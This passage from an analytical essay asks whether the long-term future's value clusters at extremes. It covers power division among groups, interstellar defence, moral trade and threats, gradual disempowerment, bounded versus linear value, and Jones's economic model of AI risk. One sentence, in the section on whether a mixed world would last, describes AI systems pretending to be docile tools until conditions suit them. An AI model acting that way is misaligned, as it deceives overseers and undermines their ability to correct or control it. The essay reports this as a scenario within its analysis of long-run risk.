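MacAskill and Assadi base their argument more on division among groups. They think groups may end up holding territories in space in rough proportion to the power each had when settlement began. If only some groups find and pursue the best use of resources, the fraction of possible value achieved is roughly the fraction of resources those groups hold, which could be anything from nearly 0 to 1. The argument works even if the best use of resources is a million times better than any other, because a group that pursues it with a third of the resources still produces a third of the possible value.

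Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that agents with different values may each expect to do better from a compromise than from a winner-takes-all fight. If two equally strong groups fought a war that destroyed a fifth of everything, each would have an even chance of winning the remaining four-fifths. That chance is worth 0.4 on average, less than the 0.5 each would get for certain from an equal split. A group with a 90% chance of victory would expect 0.72 from the war, so it would refuse an equal split but should accept nine-tenths. If both groups think they have a 90% chance of winning, though, no division will satisfy both.

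The groups also have to trust each other to keep the bargain. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how AI systems could enforce a treaty between two countries. Each country would build military and police systems that obey the treaty, and would inspect the other's systems to confirm that they do. Inspectors would have to read a system's goals from its weights, which people cannot yet do reliably.

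MacAskill, who wrote the essay, nevertheless expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all the others. The leader might be able to outgrow its rivals without conquering them. According to *How to make the future better*, a country or company that seized the solar system's unclaimed resources could gain perhaps a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun.

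If several groups do last until the settlement of other stars, distance may protect them. Besides the difficulty of aiming across light-years, an attacker has the problem of stopping. A passage in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains that a missile can hit its target at full speed, but an invasion ship has to slow down. The attacker can launch the ship with equipment at home. Nobody at the destination will help it to brake, so it has to carry its braking fuel the whole way. At speeds well below that of light, the rocket equation gives the cost:

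mass before braking / mass delivered = e^(Δ*v* / *v*ₑ),

where Δ*v* is the speed the ship has to lose and *v*ₑ is the speed of its exhaust. A ship that has to lose twice its exhaust speed must set out with about 7 tonnes for every tonne that arrives. If it has to lose five times its exhaust speed, it needs about 148 tonnes. In a video that draws on an analysis by the researcher Beren Millidge, Robert Wiblin argues that known physics strongly favours the defender in wars between galaxies, and that mature civilisations would therefore probably keep whatever galaxies they colonised first.

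The fuel problem makes it hard to seize a star system but not to wreck one, since missiles don't need to brake. Wrecking a system wouldn't help a group that wanted its rivals' resources, but it might help one that wanted to make threats. The argument also relies on today's physics, and the civilisations involved may know much more. On Earth, castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers learned to overcome them, as Forethought's essay acknowledges. Defenders in space could keep their advantage if they still had it once civilisation had discovered every important technology, because no new weapon would then appear to end it.

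If defence does prove stronger than attack, how groups first divide the stars matters a great deal. Under a "finders keepers" rule, the groups that are most powerful when settlement begins could keep almost everything, while an auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. The division might also be over quickly. The essay estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could send small spacecraft at near light speed to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it.

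### How the number of groups changes the curve

How far division fills the middle depends on how many groups there are and how alike they are. The following example uses made-up numbers and does not come from the literature. *N* groups hold equal shares of all resources. Each has a 20% chance of using its share in the best way, independently of the others, and otherwise produces almost nothing. The value of the future is the fraction of groups that succeed. The chance that exactly *k* of them succeed is

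C(*N*, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(*N* − *k*),

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* groups out of *N*. The average value is 0.2 whatever *N* is, but the shape changes a great deal.

| Number of groups | Chance of a value of 0 | Above 0 and below 0.5 | 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| 4 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| 10 | 11% | 86% | 3% |
| 100 | almost 0% | almost 100% | almost 0% |

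With one group, there are two peaks, at 0 and 1. With four groups, 0 and 0.25 each have a probability of about 41%, and 0.5 has a probability of about 15%. With a hundred groups, about 97% of the probability lies between 0.12 and 0.28.

The groups may not be independent, however. They might all consult the same AI adviser, or inherit the same mistaken philosophy from the society that sent them out. Let *r* be the probability that all the groups succeed or fail together, with a single 20% chance of success, and let them succeed or fail separately otherwise. With a hundred groups and *r* = 0.9, the future is worth 0 with a probability of 72% and 1 with a probability of 18%, which leaves only 10% for values around 0.2. The two peaks have come back. With *r* = 0.5 there are three peaks, with 40% of the probability at 0, 50% around 0.2 and 10% at 1. The variance, which measures how spread out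 the values are, is

0.16 × [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*].

Adding more groups shrinks the second term in the brackets but not the first, so averaging over any number of groups can't remove a mistake they all share.

Very unequal shares have much the same effect. If one group holds 70% of all resources and thirty others hold 1% each, the future is worth about 0.06 on average when the large group fails and about 0.76 when it succeeds, so the distribution has two peaks despite the thirty-one groups. If MacAskill is right that one country or alliance will probably become far more powerful than the rest, intermediate outcomes are less likely than one would expect from the number of surviving groups alone.

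A defender of Maxipok can also use the example to support that view. With a great many independent groups, the future is worth about 0.2 if civilisation survives and 0 if it doesn't, so outcomes again form two narrow clusters, although the upper one is low. A reformer who takes one group from guaranteed failure to guaranteed success raises the value of the future by 0.25 if there are four groups, but by only 0.01 if there are a hundred, and by almost nothing if there are a million. With that many groups, protecting survival looks like the only work worth doing.

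This is true for someone who can influence only one group. The peak is narrow because the groups' luck averages out, but people might still be able to move the whole peak by changing something that affects every group. If more careful debate before the division raised every group's chance of success from 20% to 22%, the expected value would rise from 0.2 to 0.22, whether there were four groups or a million. MacAskill and Assadi similarly suggest that slightly more representation for better moral views at the time of settlement could slightly raise the expected value of the future.

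### Trade between groups

Groups that share the universe can also trade. In an ordinary trade, both sides think themselves better off, while in a moral trade, as Toby Ord defines it in *Moral Trade*, both sides think that the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about reducing litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better as a result.

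Groups that want different things could gain vastly from trade. For example, most people might be content with Common-sense utopia, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible and so have a use for every galaxy. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority everything else, and each would consider the result close to perfect. Groups may also differ in which places they care about, how soon they want things and how much risk they will accept. Superintelligent AI could find bargains that nobody would otherwise notice and make contracts practically impossible to break. For trade with AI systems, Lovre suggests that taking their welfare seriously would signal a wish to cooperate.

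Trade of this kind moves outcomes from the middle towards the top, at least by the standards of the groups that trade. Outcomes stay in the middle when groups want as much as possible of incompatible things. Suppose two groups each hold half of all resources. Each values its own favourite use in proportion to the resources spent on it, and places no value on the other's. If each group spends its half on its own favourite use, each achieves 0.5 on its own scale. They could instead put everything into a hybrid that both value, such as beings who are both very blissful and very wise. If a unit of resources spent on the hybrid gives each group a fraction *h* of the value its favourite use would give, both achieve *h*, so both gain only if *h* is above 0.5.

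Moorhouse and MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that such hybrids are unlikely when each side's favourite use is highly specific. Similar views can be harder to reconcile than different ones. For example, two people who think worship matters most but serve different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

If the correct moral view is one on which more resources are always better, its share of resources before trade begins is crucial. Forethought's essay offers a rough guess that people with altruistic preferences will be about ten times as common among those whose wants grow roughly in proportion to resources as in the whole population. If 1% of all people were altruists, they would make up about 10% of that group, and many of them could still be wrong about what is good.

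Bargaining also gives groups a reason to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would be without Alice. If bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, or take far fewer resources to produce, then groups that used even a small fraction of all resources to carry out threats could cancel most of the value everyone else created. The future might then be worth nothing or less than nothing, even though no single group had ever taken control. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not examined threats closely, and that little public writing on the subject exists, partly because people fear that spreading the idea would make threats more likely.

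### Whether a mixed world would last

A world that stays mixed for a decade can still end at an extreme. Aaronson and Barak say humanity could shift from one of their worlds to another. In Paperclipalypse, the AI systems may pretend to be docile tools until conditions suit them, so people living through the early years could believe they were in Futurama. Small risks also add up over time, as they do in Bostrom's cycles of collapse and recovery. If a mixed world had a 5% chance in each decade of falling into a permanent extreme, it would have a 60% chance of lasting a century and an 8% chance of lasting five centuries. For a mixed world to last, therefore, either the risk must fall over time or the mixed arrangement must become permanent.

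*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a slow path to a bad outcome in which nobody has to seize power and no AI system has to plot against people. The paper notes that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people pass them on. As AI systems take over these roles, the pressure to look after people weakens. The changes also reinforce one another. Companies that employ hardly anyone can use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them, and a government that gets its revenue from those companies has less to fear from its citizens. Each replacement may look sensible to whoever makes it, but the paper argues that humans could eventually lose their influence for good, which would be an existential catastrophe.

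The argument by Kulveit and colleagues is conceptual, and it depends on people failing to act while they still can. But people might still own the companies and vote, and aligned AI advisers might warn them of what was happening. Oil-rich states are an imperfect precedent. Some governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes neglect their citizens, but Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, does not. If the argument is right, the gradual transition that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would not be enough to keep outcomes in the middle, because many small, reasonable steps could still lead to a very bad outcome.

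Competition could also erode the things that groups in a divided world care about. In a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the researcher Joe Carlsmith asked what would happen if people had already solved the technical problem of alignment. He worries that groups that care about consciousness, beauty or preventing suffering might lose to "locust-like" ones that pursue growth and power for their own sake. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025), a set of notes on a shorter version of the talk, describes two of the disadvantages. Aligned AI systems may be slower or more expensive to develop and use, and a group that refuses on principle to do certain things has fewer options than one that will do anything.

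A small disadvantage in growth can leave a group with almost none of the wealth if competition lasts long enough. Suppose two groups begin with equal wealth. One reinvests all its income and grows by 3% a year, while the other spends some of its income on things it cares about and grows by 2%. After a century the second group has about 27% of their combined wealth, and after a thousand years it has less than 0.01%. AI systems could speed this up because they can copy themselves. *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, from December 2025, restates a worry from Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* that when competitors multiply until nobody has anything to spare, any value that does not help its holders survive and multiply disappears. The Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* considers whether the agricultural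 revolution was an early example of a future that nobody chose. Farming may have made many people's lives worse, but farmers could feed larger populations and so displaced their neighbours.

A patient group could save as much as its rivals and later spend its savings on what it values. This works only if the group keeps the same aims while it waits and the competition eventually ends. Secure borders would help more, because a group that could defend its star systems would lose nothing it cared about when a neighbour grew faster. MacAskill and Assadi also expect future people to understand evolutionary pressures well enough to coordinate against them. But coordination gets harder as the number of groups rises, and the middle was so likely in the example above because there were many groups.

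Borders can't protect stars that nobody owns yet, so a group that stops to reflect before setting out will reach fewer of them. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that doing nothing about "locusts", groups that consume resources as fast as they can, would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. The commenter thought people would need serious countermeasures if defence in space were not much easier than attack.

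## How the measure of value changes the shape

Two people who agree about everything that will physically happen can still draw different curves because they disagree about what is valuable. One major disagreement is about how much value extra resources add.

### The same futures on two scales

The following example is only an illustration and does not come from any published work. Five futures are equally likely. In them, civilisation uses 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% of all reachable resources well, and spends the rest on things that are neither good nor bad. On a linear view, doubling the resources used well doubles the value, so each future is worth exactly its share. On a bounded view, value approaches a ceiling that no amount of resources can exceed. A simple formula for a bounded view is

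*v* = 1 − exp(−*s*/0.001),

where *s* is the share of resources used well. The number 0.001 determines how soon value gets close to the ceiling.

| Share of resources used well | Value on the linear view | Value on the bounded view |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.63 |
| 1% | 0.01 | almost 1 |
| 10% | 0.1 | almost 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The average value is 0.22 on the linear view and 0.73 on the bounded view. Each column has a group of low values and a group of high ones, but which futures fall in each group depends on the view. A future that uses 1% of resources well is close in value to extinction on the linear view and to the best feasible future on the bounded one.

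A bounded view can also produce a peak where a linear view has none. If the share used well ranges from one millionth to 1, with each tenfold step equally likely, then on the linear view 83% of futures are worth less than 0.1 and fewer than 1% are worth more than 0.9, so the only peak is near zero. On the bounded view, 34% are worth less than 0.1 and 44% are worth more than 0.9, so the distribution has two peaks, although 22% of the probability lies between them.

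### The case for a ceiling

The bounded argument for Dichotomy is that if value has a low ceiling, almost any civilisation that survives and does reasonably well will come close to it, so humanity either dies out early or ends up near the top. In their Forethought paper, MacAskill and Assadi find a ceiling intuitive. Few people would give up a guarantee of Common-sense utopia, the happy society of a hundred billion people, for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. But Common-sense utopia needs only one of the roughly 10²² star systems humanity could reach. As Moorhouse and MacAskill note, the gamble would be vastly better on a linear view even if the chance of success were only 0.001%.

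A ceiling on value also helps with the St Petersburg paradox. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite, but hardly anyone would pay a fortune to play. The same problem arises when the prizes are amounts of moral value. If value has a ceiling, the prizes can't keep doubling, so the expected value is finite.

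For the argument to work, the ceiling has to be low enough that most surviving civilisations come close to it, but high enough that the present world has not already reached it, since otherwise survival would add little. MacAskill and Assadi think this leaves a relatively small range. Its size depends on how large surviving civilisations tend to be. If nearly all of them filled at least a galaxy, the ceiling could be almost anywhere between the value of one good planet and that of hundreds of billions. If many stayed on one planet, the ceiling would have to be within reach of a single planet. A ceiling that is too high has little effect on how value grows with resources. If 1 replaces 0.001 in the formula, and the results are rescaled so that perfect use of all resources is still worth 1, using 10% of resources well is worth about 0.15, close to the linear value of 0.1.

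### Small changes to a large universe

A ceiling on value most naturally applies to the universe as a whole. However, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the universe probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, so humanity can make only a tiny difference to the total. Over a small enough range, any smooth value function is almost linear.

Suppose there are a million other civilisations, each as valuable as the best future humanity could achieve. Each adds 1 to a total *W*, and the value of the universe is 1 − exp(−*W*/1,000,000), which can't exceed 1. If humanity achieves half of what it could, it gets about 50.00001% of its greatest possible gain. Someone who believes in this kind of ceiling will therefore draw almost the same curve as someone who thinks value is linear. They must also accept that the happiness of ancient societies, or of aliens in distant galaxies, affects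 which actions are best today, an implication MacAskill and Assadi call absurd.

The alternative is to put the ceiling on the difference humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. This restores the bend in the curve, but it can lead to strange choices. Suppose the rest of the universe is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and humanity has two options. The first adds 50 in either case, for a total of 50 or 150. The second adds 151 if the rest is worth 0 and subtracts 50 if it is worth 100, for a total of 151 or 50. The second option is better for the universe, because it offers the same chance of 50 and replaces 150 with 151. But someone who places diminishing value on humanity's contribution may well prefer the first, because that contribution is certain to be 50. Decision theorists call this a violation of stochastic dominance, and Moorhouse and MacAskill count it as a major problem for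 such views.

### Futures worse than extinction

Even if there is a limit to how good the future can be, there may be no limit to how bad it can be. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "Common-sense Infernotopia", in which all the solar system's resources support a huge number of beings who live long lives of excruciating suffering. A decision-maker can let this happen or use a technology that will either end civilisation painlessly before the suffering begins or create ten times as many victims. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, the technology is worth using only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. They find this fairly plausible, although ten utopias do not seem ten times as good as one. However bad a hell is, expanding it enough would seem to make it twice as bad.

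If value is bounded above but not below, the distribution has a long tail below zero. Bad futures could be anywhere from slightly worse than extinction to enormously worse, with no reason to cluster at any point. This undermines Dichotomy, because one of the best things anyone could do might be to make a terrible future somewhat less terrible. If Common-sense utopia is near the upper bound and suffering adds up across 10²² star systems, the worst feasible future is more than 10²² times as bad as the best is good. Even a one-in-10²² chance of that future would then make the expected value of survival negative. MacAskill and Assadi observe that promoting human extinction might then be one of the best things to do, which is contrary to what Maxipok recommends.

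Adding a floor solves this problem but causes another. In a world already near the floor, more suffering makes almost no difference to the total. It could then be right to risk adding any amount of suffering, however large, for an even chance of creating enough good to offset the suffering already there. Moorhouse and MacAskill think any meaningful floor is implausible for this kind of reason.

Most large civilisations will probably contain both good and bad things, so the shape also depends on how a bounded view combines them. For example, one future might have 10 units of good and 1 unit of bad, while another has 5 units of good and no bad. Suppose *x* units of good have a value of 1 − exp(−*x*), and *x* units of bad have the negative of that value. Subtracting the bad units from the good before applying the formula gives the first future a value of 0.9999 and the second 0.993. Valuing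 the good and the bad separately and then adding the results gives the first future only about 0.37 and leaves the second at 0.993.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find it more natural to count good and bad things separately, but doing so makes an excellent future almost impossible. If one star system of good things is at least halfway to the ceiling, one star system of equally bad things is at least halfway to the floor. A civilisation that filled all 10²² star systems and did harm with only one part in 10²² of its resources would be worth less than 0.5. The same share of $400 trillion in world wealth is four millionths of a cent. Hardly any large civilisation could keep harm below that level, so the upper peak would nearly disappear.

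Subtracting bads from goods before applying the ceiling keeps the upper peak but makes it oddly sensitive to small changes. A future in which a million galaxies of horrors exactly cancelled many galaxies of joys would be worth 0, the same as extinction. Adding one Common-sense utopia around a single star would make it a mostly-great future. If the view also had a floor, nearly all very large civilisations would be close to the floor or the ceiling, depending on whether bad or good prevailed. Extinction, at 0, would add a third peak.

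On a linear view, small amounts of harm matter less. In a footnote to *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) mentions a draft estimate that uncertainty about morality should lead people to give bads such as suffering about four to ten times as much weight as goods. An otherwise perfect future would then be worse than extinction if suffering took up more than one-eleventh of all resources at a weight of ten, or more than one-fifth at a weight of four. MacAskill expects missed opportunities to be more common than the creation of bad things, but people can cause a lot of suffering without wanting to. Farmers do not keep animals to hurt them, yet Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering of tens of billions of farmed animals a year may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. Future companies might treat digital workers in a similar way.

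### How much better the best use could be

Outcomes might also form two clusters without any ceiling, if the best use of resources is far more efficient than the others, a claim MacAskill and Assadi call "extremity of the best". They use the name "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be a computer that generates as much pleasure as possible from each joule of energy. A civilisation that fills the universe with valorium achieves a value of 1. If every other likely use is thousands of times less efficient, a civilisation that does anything else ends up near 0, however pleasant it seems.

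The precise test for extremity of the best starts with a probability distribution over how efficiently future civilisations will use resources, assuming no early extinction. The test then excludes uses with zero or negative value and uses at least 90% as efficient as the 99.9th percentile. Extremity of the best is true if the average efficiency of the remaining uses is less than a thousandth of the average for uses at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient use of all.

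This test is demanding because a few fairly good uses can raise the average. Suppose the best use has an efficiency of 1, and 99% of the remaining uses have an efficiency of 0.0001. If the other 1% have an efficiency of 0.05, the average is about 0.0006 and the claim passes. If they have an efficiency of 0.2, the average is about 0.002 and the claim fails. So showing that the distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are fairly common, is not enough to establish the claim. Showing that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless is not enough either, since people don't choose arrangements at random.

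Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the distribution probably has a heavy tail. They point to the enormous variation in wealth, city sizes, citations of scientific papers and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes. But their conclusion requires less than MacAskill and Assadi's test does. If the best use were ten times as good as a typical one, a civilisation that used everything in the typical way would be worth 0.1, which is well below the mostly-great threshold of 0.5 but still far from zero by the standards of Dichotomy.

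Some evidence comes from people who have had extraordinary experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up "all the rest of life for a few hours" of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the bliss he felt during epileptic episodes were worth ten years of life. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would have made the trade, though they think the remarks reflect how intense the experiences were.

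*The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023) reports a small online survey of such differences, with 97 usable respondents after likely bots and careless answers were removed. Respondents recalled their most intense pleasures and pains, scored them from 0 to 10, and said how many times more intense the strongest was than the second strongest. The median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain. In simulations, the answers fitted a heavy-tailed distribution of experiences better than a normal one.

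Gómez-Emilsson and Percy use these results to support the idea that the most intense experiences are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest. If each step doubles the intensity, six or seven steps are enough to cover that range. A factor of a thousand would take ten steps, and the survey doesn't show that there are that many. More than 85% of respondents described a bigger ratio than their own scores out of ten implied. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suspect this is because the scale squeezes extreme experiences together, but they acknowledge that some respondents may have exaggerated the ratios or struggled with the numbers, and they call for a larger study.

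Weber-Fechner laws are evidence on the other side. Under these laws, the felt strength of light, sound or weight grows with the logarithm of its physical strength. If each doubling of a stimulus adds one step to the sensation, making the stimulus a thousand times stronger adds only about ten steps. MacAskill and Assadi cite some evidence that pleasant feelings follow a similar pattern, but note that it might hold within each kind of experience and not between kinds. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but holding one baby may still be many times better than eating ice cream.

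Choices between gambles also count against a factor of a thousand. MacAskill and Assadi compare ten years as good as the best moments of your life with three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years of neutral existence. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so anyone who prefers the first option implicitly judges the best possible experience to be less than about 1,200 times as good as their own best moments. MacAskill and Assadi think most people would prefer the first option or be unsure.

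A weakness of this test is that nobody can imagine the best possible experience. Humans may also have evolved an unusually low limit on joy. An animal can lose all its future chances to reproduce in a few minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time, so there was more selection pressure for intense pain than for intense joy. Minds designed for joy might feel it as intensely as humans feel the worst pain.

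The question is harder still if pleasure is not all that matters. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, for example, it is unclear how anyone could find out whether the deepest possible appreciation is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about "extremity of the best". Even if that claim is true, a universe divided among several groups could have an intermediate value.

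### Value as a product of factors

A civilisation can also lose most of its potential value through one mistake. Moorhouse and MacAskill list many questions that future people might get wrong, including how many people to create, what rights to give digital minds, what makes a life go well, and how to share out the stars. Opposite choices can be disastrous on different moral views, so often no option is safe. If digital minds have no rights, their owners may mistreat vast numbers of them, but if digital minds have full voting rights, they may soon outnumber human voters and control society, which would be a disaster on views that give special importance to human values.

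A simple model treats the value of the future as the product of independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A society might score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. Its average score is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02 because one score is so low. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a person whose life is going well except for severe depression. That person's overall wellbeing may be much closer to average than to the best.

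With five factors, the mean value is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a 75th percentile of 0.034 and a 99.9th percentile of about 0.48, so fewer than one future in a thousand is worth more than 0.5. The results in this model depend heavily on the number of factors.

| Number of factors | Mean value | Futures worth less than 0.1 | Futures worth more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10% | 50% |
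| 2 | 0.25 | 33% | 15% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 60% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 92% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 0.001 | more than 99.9% | about 4 in a billion |

The model doesn't produce two peaks. With *N* factors, the probability density at a value *v* is

(−ln *v*)^(*N* − 1) / (*N* − 1)!

For two or more factors, this density falls steadily as *v* rises from 0 to 1, so the distribution has a single peak near zero and a long, thin tail towards 1. This shape supports the belief that most surviving civilisations will fall far short of the best, but it gives no reason to expect a cluster of excellent ones.

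The results depend on which future is assigned a value of 1. In the model, 1 means perfection on every factor. The best feasible future is the one at the 99.99th percentile, which has a value of only about 0.64 when there are five factors. If that future is assigned 1 instead, the mean rises to about 0.05, and the share of mostly-great futures rises from 0.08% to about 0.6%.

The factors may also be correlated, since a wiser civilisation might do better on most of them. In the extreme case where all five factors always have the same score, the mean is 0.17 and 13% of futures are worth more than 0.5. Most of the probability is still near zero, and there is no upper peak.

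An upper peak appears if some civilisations deliberately aim for the best and succeed. A future with five equal factors has to score about 0.98 on each to be worth 0.9. That is very unlikely by chance but might be normal for people who know what is good and have the power to achieve it. If a tenth of surviving civilisations did this and the rest scored at random, a second peak would contain about 10% of the probability. Moorhouse and MacAskill limit their narrow-target idea to futures in which people try no harder than today to find and promote what is best. Whether people will try harder is a question about moral convergence, which the model leaves out.

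The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, since a product of positive numbers can't be negative. If one of the five factors could fall anywhere from −1 to 1, perhaps because it represented how digital minds were treated, half of all futures would be worse than extinction and the mean would be zero. Outcomes would still cluster around zero, but with a tail on each side.

### Averaging over moral theories

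MacAskill and Assadi argue that uncertainty about which of these views is right makes Dichotomy less plausible, since averaging across views tends to fill in the middle. Someone who thinks the linear and bounded views from the first example are each 50% likely to be correct might value a future by averaging its value under each. Using 0.1% of resources well is then worth 0.32, using 1% is worth 0.50, and using 10% is worth 0.55, which puts three of the five futures in the middle.

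However, the 1% future is worth 0.01 on one theory and almost 1 on the other, so neither theory values it anywhere near the average of 0.50. The average is useful for deciding which risks are worth taking, but it doesn't mean the future is likely to be middling. To estimate how good the future will be according to whichever theory is correct, one should mix the two distributions without averaging the values. In this example, the mixture has 50% of its probability at or below 0.1, 10% at 0.63, and 40% at or near 1.

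Averaging also requires a common scale. Setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on both theories assumes that the same amount is at stake on each. A defender of Dichotomy can reply that far more is at stake on some theories, and that those theories should dominate the average. If the difference in value between extinction and the best future is a thousand times larger on the linear view than on the bounded one, the averages change as follows.

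| Share of resources used well | Average with equal stakes | Average with linear stakes 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.32 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.011 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The middle is almost empty again, and the averages are nearly the same as the linear values.

There is no agreed way to compare stakes between theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the method of giving every theory the same difference in value between extinction and the best future, because it makes a theory's weight depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, someone who learned this would have had to cut the value she gave to any given number of happy lives on the unbounded view to less than a billionth of what it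 had been.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think it more plausible to scale theories so that values vary by the same amount on each, across a fixed range of outcomes. On a linear view, almost all outcomes are near zero and a few are far above the rest, so this method places the best outcomes much further from extinction on a linear view than on a bounded one. The choice of method can reverse a decision. They compare a cautious option, with a 90% chance of Common-sense utopia, to a bold one with a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The cautious option is far better if the distance from extinction to the best future is the same on every theory. It is only slightly better if values vary equally on each theory, and much worse under another method that compares theories in pairs.

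The appeal to high stakes gives little support to the argument from a ceiling. MacAskill and Assadi check five methods of comparison and find that none makes the best futures better on a bounded view than on an unbounded one. The appeal gives more support to extremity of the best, because on two of the methods the best futures are better if that claim is true. Someone who thought the claim unlikely might then still have to act as though it were true.

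MacAskill and Assadi answer that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. Suppose the best use of resources is probably ten times as good as the others, but might be a thousand times as good, or a hundred thousand, or ten million. If each theory is a tenth as likely as the one before but has a hundred times as much at stake, it contributes ten times as much to the average. The total grows without limit, as in the St Petersburg game, and the most extreme theory imaginable always matters most. They conclude that these methods probably give too much weight to theories with enormous upsides. A few months earlier, in *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill had used an argument similar to the one criticized here, and considered it fairly robust. They argued that uncertainty about whether the distribution of efficiency has a heavy tail is enough to give the expected distribution a heavy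 tail.

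## Economic models and market prices

Economists usually rank possible futures by how much people can consume. This avoids most disputes about what is valuable and gives predictions researchers can compare with growth figures and bond prices. But a model's distribution of outcomes may have two peaks only because its author allowed two outcomes.

### A choice between growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines a society whose only decision is how long to use a powerful AI system. Each year of use raises consumption by about 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. If the society stops after *T* years, the chance of survival is e^(−0.01*T*), and survivors permanently consume e^(0.1*T*) times as much as people do today.

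Whether the gains from AI justify the risk depends on how much people value being alive compared with consuming more. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and yearly consumption per person at about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. If another year of AI use brings a 10% gain in consumption and a 1% risk of losing everything, the gain outweighs the risk as long as a year of life is worth less than 10/1 = 10 years of consumption.

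If utility is logarithmic, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and the value of a year of life rises only with the logarithm of consumption. For that value to rise from 6 to 10, consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years, during which the total risk of extinction is about one in three. The parameter γ measures how fast utility flattens as consumption grows, and it equals 1 for logarithmic utility. If γ is 2, society should stop using the system after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. If γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, when the total risk is 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the threshold falls from 10 to 5. The value of a year of life starts above that, at 6, so society should not use the system at all. Jones says he made up both yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off.

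In a second version of the model, society runs the whole risk at once, when it adopts the technology. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10% yearly growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% yearly growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because utility has a ceiling. Longer lives justify much more, since an extra year of life doesn't lose its worth as people get richer. With infinite consumption and a γ of 2, giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population.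 He notes that many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and that view would lower the acceptable risks.

Jones assumes the two results, so his model is not evidence that they are the likely ones. It does show how a ceiling on utility changes the distance between outcomes. If γ is 2 and today's consumption is 1, his formula for utility is 7 − 1/*c*. Life today then has a utility of 6, infinite consumption 7, and extinction 0. If AI progress stopped tomorrow, the world would still have 86% of the highest possible utility. As with a low ceiling on value, outcomes fall into two clusters, but the upper one includes ordinary prosperity.

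### Weak links

Jones's later work gives reasons to doubt that growth would be so fast. Most production needs many different tasks, and those that machines can't do hold back the rest. Economists call these tasks weak links or bottlenecks. A simple way to represent them is to make output the harmonic mean of the amounts done of each task:

*Y* = *N* / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + … + 1/*x*ₙ),

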